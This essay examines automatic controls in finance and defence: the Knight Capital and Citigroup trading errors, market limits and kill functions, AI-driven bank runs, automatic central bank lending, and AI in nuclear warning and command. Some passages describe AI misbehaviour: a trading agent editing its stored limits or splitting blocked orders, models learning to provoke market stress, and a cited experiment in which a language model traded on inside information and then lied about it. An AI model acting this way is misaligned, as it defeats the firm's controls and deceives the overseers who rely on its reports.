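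1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards.
3. In July 2012 the new code reused a flag, or setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

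When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

From about 8:01 that morning, some early orders caused a Knight system to send staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. Anyone who had understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the server before the market opened at 9:30.

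### Why it took 45 minutes to stop

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The position was in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

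Knight relied mainly on its technicians to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, presumably because it was the most recent change. Orders reaching those servers then switched on Power Peg there too, which made the problem worse. The technicians had to understand the fault to repair the router, but they could have disconnected it knowing only that it was malfunctioning. However, nobody had told them when to do so.

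The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but it became final only when Knight disposed of the shares. During the 45 minutes, the firm's exposure grew to $6.65 billion, as it bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning them) another $3.15 billion. That is about $2.5 million a second, so at the average pace the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second.

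The estimates below show roughly how much Knight would have saved by stopping earlier. They assume that Knight's positions grew steadily and that each dollar of exposure cost it about 7 cents, as it did in the end. The $100 million limit and the five-minute reaction are hypothetical.

| What stops the trading | Time taken | Exposure | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit at $2m | under 1 second | $2m | $0.1m |
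| Automatic limit at $100m | 41 seconds | $100m | $7m |
| A person, after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740m | $51m |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65bn | $460m |

Early losses would probably have been even smaller, because Knight's own orders were moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Even a limit fifty times as high as the one on the account would have prevented nearly all the damage if it had blocked orders.

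### American limits and European kill functions

The American market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required such limits, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must have controls designed to reject orders that would take it past a preset credit or capital limit, that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

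Knight had checks at earlier stages, but not enough after the router split up a customer's order. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault. A price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much, so the firm knew how to build one.

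Knight's compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether its other systems could send orders by mistake. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

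European rules also require automatic limits and add a kill function. Article 12 of the technical standards, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, though the firm doesn't need a single button for all its systems.

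The American rule stops a bad order before it reaches the exchange, whereas the kill function withdraws orders that are already there. The kill function also usually depends on somebody deciding to use it. On the trading platform described in CQG's *Emergency Controls*, for example, the user must confirm before anything is cancelled. This is a sensible precaution against accidental use, but it doesn't help a firm that hasn't noticed the problem. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight either, because it would not have reversed trades already made, and the router would have kept sending new orders until somebody disconnected it.

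### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, Citigroup in London sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, although it had far more automatic protection than Knight had ten years earlier. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade in index futures. A tool for assembling the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, which made the order $444 billion.

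The trader then checked a field that should have shown the order's value. A data feed was missing, so the system multiplied 58 million by a price of −1 and showed −58 million. The trader saw the expected figure and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58m |
| Order entered | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard limits | $248bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7bn |
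| Accepted for trading | $189bn |
| Suspended by other automatic controls during trading | $163bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4bn |

The hard limits, which a trader could not override, applied to each company's shares separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed were each within these limits, averaging about $670 million, although their total was absurd.

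Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to the whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The New York limit was $4 billion, almost seventy times the sale the trader intended but less than 1 per cent of the order entered. The same limit in London would have stopped the entire order and would rarely have interfered with ordinary business.

Citigroup sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion because its algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day. This gave people time to intervene, which they had not had with Knight's router. Even so, the sales coincided with a fall of just over 4 per cent in a European share index within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

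One of the automatic controls was also too loose. It suspended sales of a share once the price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody had reviewed the change in the two years since, and the control suspended only eight orders on the day.

### Warnings that a person can dismiss

Before any shares were sold, a box containing 711 warnings appeared on the trader's screen, with 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings concerned hard limits and the others were soft warnings, which the trader could override all at once. The trader overrode them without reading the whole list. The one warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom, and it gave no figure because of the missing data.

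Both regulators criticised the design of the first box, but a second box then showed the correct total, about $196 billion after the hard limits, and the trader clicked "OK". The regulators don't explain why in their notices. The trader had just seen the expected figure and may have treated the second box as a formality. If so, a shorter list of warnings might not have helped.

The staff responsible for catching such errors did no better. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff were phoning colleagues and checking news services to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team emailed about the rest 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

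The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 on a separate display of the firm's risk, and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million, more than the mistake had cost.

A warning that somebody can dismiss works only if that person recognises the error, and a trader who has just made a mistake is badly placed to do so. Such soft warnings are still useful for unusual but legitimate orders, which a hard limit would block, but they need to make the person check something. In a briefing for national regulators, ESMA (2026) strongly recommends soft warnings but treats hard limits as compulsory. It says that a block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard limit, and that overriding a soft warning should take some active input, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, a trader asked to retype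 the value of the basket would presumably have entered $58 million, which software could have compared with $196 billion.

*Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, recommends that staff record why they released an order after a soft warning and that a supervisor review their reasons. This is practical for a few large orders a day but would have been useless against Knight's router, which sent millions of orders in less than an hour.

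### Cutting off a firm in the middle of a hedge

Stopping a firm's trading can create losses as well as prevent them. Dealers buy and sell to offset the risks they take on for clients, and a firm that can't trade is left holding those risks. Citigroup's mistaken order was meant to hedge an exposure of about $1.075 billion that the trader expected the firm to have from a client's trade. If Citigroup had shut down all its trading at that point, a 4 per cent fall in share prices would have cost it about $43 million, nearly as much as the mistake did.

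An earlier accident at Citigroup shows how a block can leave a firm with only one side of a trade. In May 2018 Citigroup was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to transfer a client's holding from another bank. The exchange automatically rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part through before the auction closed. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares without a matching sale. Its purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

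The objection is serious for automatic shutdowns of a whole firm. If the hypothetical trading firm discussed earlier could not hedge during a shutdown, and this raised the cost of a false trigger from $1 million to $10 million, its two false triggers a year would cost $20 million, more than the $16 million its automatic control saved.

This objection is much weaker against a control that stops only the faulty program. Knight could in principle have disconnected its router and used other systems to reduce its positions. The European requirement to trace each order to its source makes such a selective cut-off possible, and CQG's platform lets a user cancel the orders of one algorithm or trader, or only the sell orders. ESMA describes a range of responses, from stopping one algorithm in one market to withdrawing from the market altogether.

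A limit could also reject orders that add to the firm's exposure while still accepting those that reduce it. But this requires accurate, up-to-date records of what the firm holds, and Knight's monitoring system was giving inaccurate reports during the incident. A firm without reliable records must either stop trading and hold positions it can't measure, or keep trading while its exposure grows. Stopping is usually safer, because its losses then depend on how far prices move and no longer on how long the fault lasts.

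### Controls for AI trading

Most recent guidance applies existing controls to AI instead of adding new ones. In its briefing, ESMA notes that some firms use machine learning to generate trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA tells firms to account for the risks of such signals when they set their limits. It also wants firms to compare the running total of small orders with the original order, the check that Knight's router lacked.

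A limit on order size works the same way whether the order comes from a person, a fixed rule or a neural network, and nobody has to understand how the network reached its decision.

Learning systems are harder to test because they change. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reproduces ESMA's list of changes that may require new tests, including retraining a machine-learning component and altering the logic of a kill switch. However, ESMA's briefing is not binding, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk.

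American guidance has begun to cover AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions by themselves. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reports that FINRA first discussed their risks in its annual report of December 2025. According to the summary in Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), agents may need new kinds of supervision, including records of their actions and restrictions on the systems they can reach.

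Firms may have trouble applying their trading controls if nobody is clearly in charge of them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand well how they worked.

Firms need to restrict who can change a hard limit, because anyone who can change it can get around it. ESMA says traders should not be able to bypass a limit by changing its settings or by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. An AI agent rewarded for completing trades might learn to do either. If it can edit the file in which the firm stores its limits, those limits are no harder to override than the warnings at Citigroup were.

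## AI-driven bank runs and automatic central bank lending

Limits on a firm's orders can catch a trader's mistake, but they would not stop a bank run, because the customers withdrawing their money may all be acting sensibly. A bank promises to repay deposits on demand but puts most of the money into loans and bonds that take years to pay back. Suppose 100 depositors each have $1 million in a bank that holds $20 million in cash and loans that will eventually repay $85 million. If everyone waits, the bank can pay them all. If it has to sell the loans today for only $65 million, it can repay the first 85 depositors who ask, and the last 15 may get nothing.

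Each depositor has to weigh two possible mistakes. Leaving a bank that survives costs c, in lost interest and inconvenience. Staying in a bank that fails costs L. If q is the chance of failure, it is better to leave when

q > c / (c + L)

A company that would lose $10,000 by moving its deposit and $1 million if the bank failed should move the deposit once q passes about 1 per cent. Its finance director would be right to move it even if 98 per cent sure that the bank would survive. Because q depends largely on what other depositors do, this is another case of the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Deposit insurance removes the fear by reducing L to almost nothing, but in the United States it covers only $250,000 per depositor for each type of account at a bank.

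### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served venture capital firms and the start-ups they funded, and about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. Its ten largest depositors held an average of $1.3 billion. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the loss on bonds it planned to hold to maturity was $15.1 billion, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity, according to Scott and Kortje's *Lender of Last Resort* (2025).

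On the evening of 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. The next day its shares fell by 60 per cent. Venture capital firms told their start-ups to withdraw their money, and founders spread the news in group chats. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion that day, a quarter of the bank's deposits. By the following morning they had signalled plans to withdraw another $100 billion, Michigan Public (2023) reported from a Senate hearing. Together, these withdrawals would have taken about four-fifths of the deposits SVB held at the end of 2022.

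The Federal Reserve can lend to a solvent bank through its discount window, but only against collateral, and at the end of 2022 SVB had just $5.3 billion of unused collateral there. Scott and Kortje, relying largely on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describe three attempts to find more money on 9 March:

1. SVB asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, a government-sponsored lender, for $20 billion. The lender has to issue debt to fund its loans, and it was too late in the day to do so. It offered a smaller loan, which SVB turned down, according to Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*.
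2. SVB asked the same lender to transfer $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve. The lender could not complete the necessary steps that day.
3. SVB asked BNY Mellon, which held securities for it, to send $20 billion of them to the Federal Reserve. BNY Mellon extended its own deadline, but the Federal Reserve required a test trade first and did not extend its 7 p.m. cut-off.

The securities arrived the next morning, when $20 billion was no longer nearly enough. California's banking regulator closed SVB before it opened for business.

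Supervisors also learned of the run late. SVB told them on the morning of 9 March that deposits were stable, and Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, heard of the trouble only that afternoon (Reuters, 2023).

Scott and Kortje think faster lending might have averted SVB's failure, but the other two large banks that failed in the crisis give reasons for doubt. The Federal Reserve did extend its hours for Signature Bank, which still failed two days later. First Republic borrowed up to $109 billion from the discount window and lasted until May, but it was paying more interest on its emergency loans than it earned on its assets. SVB was barely solvent at market prices, and the California regulator cited insolvency as well as lack of cash. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that collateral placed in advance would have made the failure less disruptive but would not have prevented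 it, according to a summary by the consultancy FedFin (2023).

### From days to minutes

People using their phones caused the run on Silicon Valley Bank. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025) that AI could make the next crisis much faster. They are mainly concerned with banks and other financial firms, which lend to each other and own many of the same assets.

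On most days a bank tries to make a profit, but on perhaps one day in a thousand it tries to survive. When a shock hits, it can "stay", by continuing to lend and perhaps even buying what others are selling, or "run", by selling assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding. Running is costly if the shock passes, but in a real crisis the first bank to run gets the best prices. Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) give the collapse of the investment firm Archegos as an example. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

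AI systems could analyse a shock and act on it within seconds. They may also reach the same conclusion, because many firms buy systems from the same few vendors and train them on similar data. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann add that firms may retrain their models at about the same time, so that even systems from different vendors respond alike.

This similarity could make simultaneous runs much more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose ten banks each have a 5 per cent chance of running needlessly in a minor scare. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five run together is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten use the same model and data, and so always make the same choice, the chance is 1 in 20.

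Real banks would not decide independently even with different models, because each can see prices fall when another sells. An AI system may treat the fall as evidence of a crisis and sell too, which lowers prices further. This can happen without the systems communicating. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. They also expect AI to absorb small shocks better than people do, so markets might look calmer until a large shock comes.

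### What officials have found so far

Nobody has yet documented a bank run driven by AI. The documented cases of fast runs, crowded trades and gains from selling first involved people or simpler programs. Danielsson and Uthemann predict from theory that AI will shorten a whole banking crisis to minutes, but they have not tested this against data.

It also depends on how much firms let AI decide. Danielsson says that banks' treasury departments, which manage their cash, are already among the banks' largest users of AI, though he gives no figures. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending or trading. Firms thought the systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. Both accounts could be true if treasuries use older kinds of machine learning, or use AI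 to forecast cash needs but leave transfers to staff.

The Bank's committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. A year earlier, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) had described how AI might lead firms to take similar positions and make forced sales worse in a crisis. It cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) consultation in which market participants most often named herding and market concentration as risks of generative AI. It also cited the view of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, that AI could help investment managers tailor portfolios to each client and so might make investors' holdings less alike.

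By July 2026 the Bank was more worried about cyber attacks. It described "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" from cyber and operational weaknesses, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. Such attacks could still lead to a run. Danielsson points out that a convincing deepfake about a failing bank could start one before anyone had time to check it.

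### Lending that starts by itself

Danielsson and Uthemann's remedy is for central banks to commit to lending automatically when a trigger is met. They propose two versions and think authorities will probably need both. In the simpler one, banks get access to cash or securities once market indicators cross a fixed threshold. Other financial firms might too, if they are large enough in important markets.

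In the second version, the central bank has its own AI system with direct links to the systems of private firms. It could query those systems about how they would react to a fall in prices or an offer of loans, without seeing the firms' data. In a crisis it would simulate several responses, choose the best and carry it out, either by itself or under the supervision of a person who could stop it. Several authorities could train the system together by federated learning, in which each trains a model on its own data and shares only the model weights.

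Automatic central bank lending is meant to change what firms do before any money moves. Suppose that running needlessly costs a firm 1 and staying too long costs it 9. Under the formula for leaving a bank, the firm should run once the chance of a crisis passes 10 per cent. If guaranteed loans cut the cost of staying too long to 3, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. The chance of a crisis also falls, since other firms have less reason to run. If firms believe the promise of loans, the central bank may have to lend very little.

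A facility like this needs at least four design choices, and Danielsson and Uthemann discuss only the trigger and the collateral in any detail.

Market indicators are suitable triggers for automatic lending in a crisis that affects many firms at once, but they might have missed a run on a single bank, such as SVB. A trigger could instead use the bank's outflows, taken from payment records because the bank's own reports may be out of date. With a trigger set at a loss of 10 per cent of deposits in a day, SVB would have reached it after about $17 billion of withdrawals. If its $42 billion of withdrawals had been spread evenly over ten hours, that would have taken about four hours. If they had been spread evenly over half an hour, it would have taken 12 minutes, which is too short for a committee to meet but long enough for software to act.

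Banks would have to place collateral with the central bank beforehand and agree on the "haircut", the amount by which the central bank's loan falls short of the collateral's value, because nobody could properly value tens of billions of dollars of business loans in one afternoon. Scott and Kortje estimate that SVB needed about $101 billion on 10 March. At the end of 2022 it had long-term bonds worth $76 billion and business loans of about $74 billion, and it owed the Federal Home Loan Bank $13 billion. Before the crisis the Federal Reserve's haircut on such bonds was between 1 and 5 per cent, according to Brookings. With a 5 per cent haircut on the bonds and a hypothetical 40 per cent on the loans, SVB could have borrowed roughly $104 billion after allowing for that debt. With 50 per cent on the loans, it could have borrowed only $96 billion, less than it needed.

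The value of the collateral sets a natural limit on automatic lending. A lower cap would protect the central bank, but if depositors knew that it covered only half of what they might withdraw, they would have a reason to withdraw their money before the lending ran out.

Someone needs the power to stop automatic lending if the trigger malfunctions or the bank is insolvent. But firms will put less trust in a promise that an official can withdraw at the worst moment, which is Schelling's objection to loopholes. One compromise would be to let supervisors exclude a bank before a run starts, and to allow suspension during a run only on a few published grounds.

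A false alarm that triggers automatic lending does much less harm than one that triggers most other kinds of automatic response. If the bank is sound and the collateral is good, the central bank gets its money back with interest. Automatic lending would work best against a false rumour, because the money could arrive before anyone had disproved it. It would help less against an attack on the payment system, which might prevent the loans from reaching the banks.

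### Gaming, moral hazard and discretion

Firms may learn to exploit a published trigger. Circuit breakers already give traders reasons to act before a known threshold is reached, and a firm that wanted cheap central bank money might try to push an indicator past the trigger. The Bank of England has warned that AI trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely. Danielsson himself says fixed rules are an unusually good target for AI to optimise against. He thinks policies with shifting objectives are harder to exploit, which favours the version run by the central bank's AI.

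That version also has problems, some of which Danielsson and Uthemann identify themselves. They argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in its training data. Danielsson adds that authorities will mostly use the same few models as private firms and so miss the same risks. The links between systems also work only if the banks' systems answer honestly. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model told to obey securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it. A bank's system might likewise tell the central bank that it would not join a run and then join one. A fixed threshold is more predictable than this version, although banks can game it more easily.

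Guaranteed loans may also encourage banks to hold less cash and take more risk, a problem economists call moral hazard. Danielsson and Uthemann answer that haircuts and collateral requirements set in advance would limit this. These would protect only the central bank's money. If a bank is insolvent, an automatic loan lets the fastest depositors withdraw in full and gives the central bank a claim on the best assets, leaving the deposit insurer and the slower depositors with the rest. The 2023 bank failures cost the American deposit insurance fund about $38 billion even though officials were deciding case by case.

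Central banks have traditionally preferred to leave some doubt about whom they will rescue, partly to make banks more careful. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this doubt becomes dangerous when firms can act in minutes. If a bank's AI system predicts that help will come too late, running may be the bank's best choice, so an unprepared central bank could cause the crisis it hopes to manage. This is a good argument against slow help, but it doesn't show that help must be automatic. A central bank could announce clear lending terms and still have an official on duty to approve each loan, if that official could act within minutes. Scott and Kortje recommend something closer to this, with longer hours for transferring collateral, instant transfers and a public commitment to support solvent banks.

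Danielsson and Uthemann name no authority that has adopted their facility. They note that some existing crisis facilities have triggers, but most depend on human decisions and even committee meetings. In March 2026, British regulators proposed that banks prepare better for sudden withdrawals, including by placing collateral at the Bank of England in advance. This would remove one of the delays SVB faced, but officials would still decide whether to lend.

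## AI in nuclear warning and command

A government can't call back a ballistic missile, whereas a central bank can usually recover money it lends by mistake. There is no sign that any government has given AI the authority to launch a missile. But AI is spreading into the systems that detect attacks, advise leaders and carry their orders, where it can still influence decisions.

### What is in use and what is planned

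By some estimates, American NC3 consists of more than 200 separate systems, many of them dating from the Cold War. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe where software already does part of the work and where AI might do more:

| Function | Automation in use | AI in development or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Analyses sensor data and raises an alert when readings pass preset thresholds | Combines satellite, radar and intelligence data, and separates warheads from decoys |
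| Advice to leaders | Tracks the readiness of forces and presents options | Recommends courses of action and simulates their results |
| Targeting | Calculates flight paths and plans launches | Revises and ranks targets continuously |
| Communications | Composes coded orders after a person has decided | Finds routes for messages when links fail or come under attack |

Much of the last column is inference, because the details are secret. Saltini and colleagues expect a new naval data link to include AI, although its maker, BAE Systems, doesn't mention any. In July 2025 they thought it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI had begun, and cited work by OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear laboratories. But that work involves research and the study of risks, not warning or command. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly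 into its NC3 systems, though he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain".

Officials have said more about their general plans for AI than about the details. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives two examples. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system to find connections that analysts might miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data.

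Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continued, for instance on protecting NC3 against cyber attacks. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and had used it to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

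This is only partly reassuring, because leaders in a nuclear crisis would rely on the same intelligence and planning staffs.

### Delegation through advice

AI can take over part of a decision by filtering what leaders see, ranking their options, or setting the pace, while the president keeps the sole authority to launch.

Filtering is the hardest to notice. When software removes missile tracks it classifies as false, officers never examine them, so they can't override a mistaken removal. Shanahan worries that leaders may not realise AI has shaped their understanding of a crisis. For example, a language model might introduce a mistake into a routine intelligence summary that analysts later use in a nuclear assessment. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options.

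AI would have a more visible role if it were used to rank options. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes that American planners use AI to predict how an enemy would respond to each option. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model's output is a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks in reply, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.

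Peters wants commanders to treat these figures as one input among several, and he is right that they already have to make such guesses. But nobody could check the figures. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a strike on Hawaii was no higher than 2 per cent, someone would have to observe about 150 similar attacks in which Hawaii was not struck. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts better than people do, but for nuclear war there is no record that could show whether it does.

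AI has already changed the pace of conventional targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the American army's 18th Airborne Corps used a system called Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of over 2,000. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Twenty people approving as many targets as 2,000 once did can hardly check each one as carefully. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about acting on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them.

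An enemy's speed would also matter in a nuclear crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions whether control means much if events move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up. In that case, AI would have taken over much of the sensor and the trigger, two of the six parts of a delegated decision, although the authority and the response would still belong to the president.

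### Two sensors, one model

According to Saltini and colleagues, the American warning system applies dual phenomenology, which means it raises an alert only if two independent sensors agree. But modernisation plans include using AI to combine data from many sensors, which can undermine this rule.

One is cueing, in which a satellite report prompts the radar software to search a particular patch of sky and accept a fainter echo than usual. This helps the radar track a real missile, but also makes it more likely to confirm a false alarm. In the earlier example, the second sensor wrongly confirmed 1 in 1,000 false alarms, and two agreeing sensors were right about 67 per cent of the time. If cueing raised the rate of wrong confirmations to 1 in 50, there would be 100 false confirmations and ten real attacks in 10,000 years, so a confirmed alarm would be real only 9 per cent of the time.

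The satellite and radar models may also share errors because of how they are trained. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers have to rely partly on simulations. If both models learn from the same simulated attacks, the same unusual event may fool them both, even though one sensor measures heat and the other radio echoes.

Fusion can also hide disagreement between sensors. An officer who sees a single figure, such as a 90 per cent chance of attack, can't tell whether both sensors reported missiles or one reported them with high confidence and the other detected nothing. A safer design would use fusion to track missiles but keep a separate assessment from each type of sensor for deciding whether an attack is real.

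### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to American officers, argued in *America Needs a Dead Hand* that the United States might need an automated system for nuclear retaliation. The article appears on the website of the Air Force's Air University.

Lowther and McGiffin's argument began with shrinking warning time. Soviet bombers took hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Stealthy cruise missiles might get through undetected and destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. They feared that a president would no longer have time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it, and that an enemy who knew this might be tempted to strike.

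Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted "eerie similarities" to Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that, unlike Perimeter, their system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. The system would therefore have more discretion than Perimeter had and would not have to wait for nuclear explosions.

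Lowther and McGiffin presented this as one of four options. The United States could also make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI was "no panacea" and could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as a program learns the board game Go.

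O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the claim that warning time was shrinking. He pointed out that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over long distances. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could hit ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a real danger, but one that had existed for decades.

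O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with unreliable information. A Go program always knows where the pieces are, but an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a nuclear war and destroy some of those sensors once fighting began. He preferred cheaper precautions, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight, and sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government was gone.

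In his reply, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He argued that AI's limitations might not last, that people make mistakes too, and that an AI system could have layers of protection, as human command does. He was right about the pace of AI, but that doesn't answer O'Brien's point about data, because even a far better model can't recover information from a satellite the enemy has destroyed.

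The proposal might also fail against the stealthy missiles that Lowther and McGiffin feared. If existing sensors missed them, an automatic system would miss them too, however quickly it could decide, unless AI also improved detection. And submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later, so the United States doesn't have to respond within minutes to be sure of responding. It does need someone with the authority to give the order, but O'Brien's letters or a clear line of succession could address that without a machine.

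### Using AI to gain time

AI could instead give leaders longer to think by shortening the steps before the decision. In the earlier timetable for an attack by land-based missiles, a president had about eight minutes after radars confirmed the warning, minus the time his staff took to reach and brief him. If AI cut that time from three minutes to one, he would have seven minutes to decide instead of five.

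AI might save far more time before any launch. O'Brien, who opposed automatic retaliation, cites the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. American intelligence had photographed it loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and then unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis of October 1962. Analysts put the evidence together only in January 1963, so during the crisis American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without it. Software that connected the photographs in time could have given Kennedy's advisers days to consider their significance.

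AI could also reduce false alarms. Agahi suggests that it could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or recognise the odd readings of a faulty sensor. Suppose such software removed nine in ten of the satellite's false alarms and never discarded a real attack. In the earlier example, that would leave 500 false alarms and ten real attacks in 10,000 years, so only 2 per cent of alarms from the satellite alone would be real. But if an independent radar also had to confirm each alarm, the share of confirmed alarms that were real would rise from 67 to about 95 per cent. The benefit is large as long as the two sensors stay independent.

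The software would be better at recognising missiles than intentions. Tests and space launches provide plenty of examples of rockets, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are very few nuclear crises to learn from. The Soviet missiles that alarmed American officers in March 1980 were real, but they were not part of an attack.

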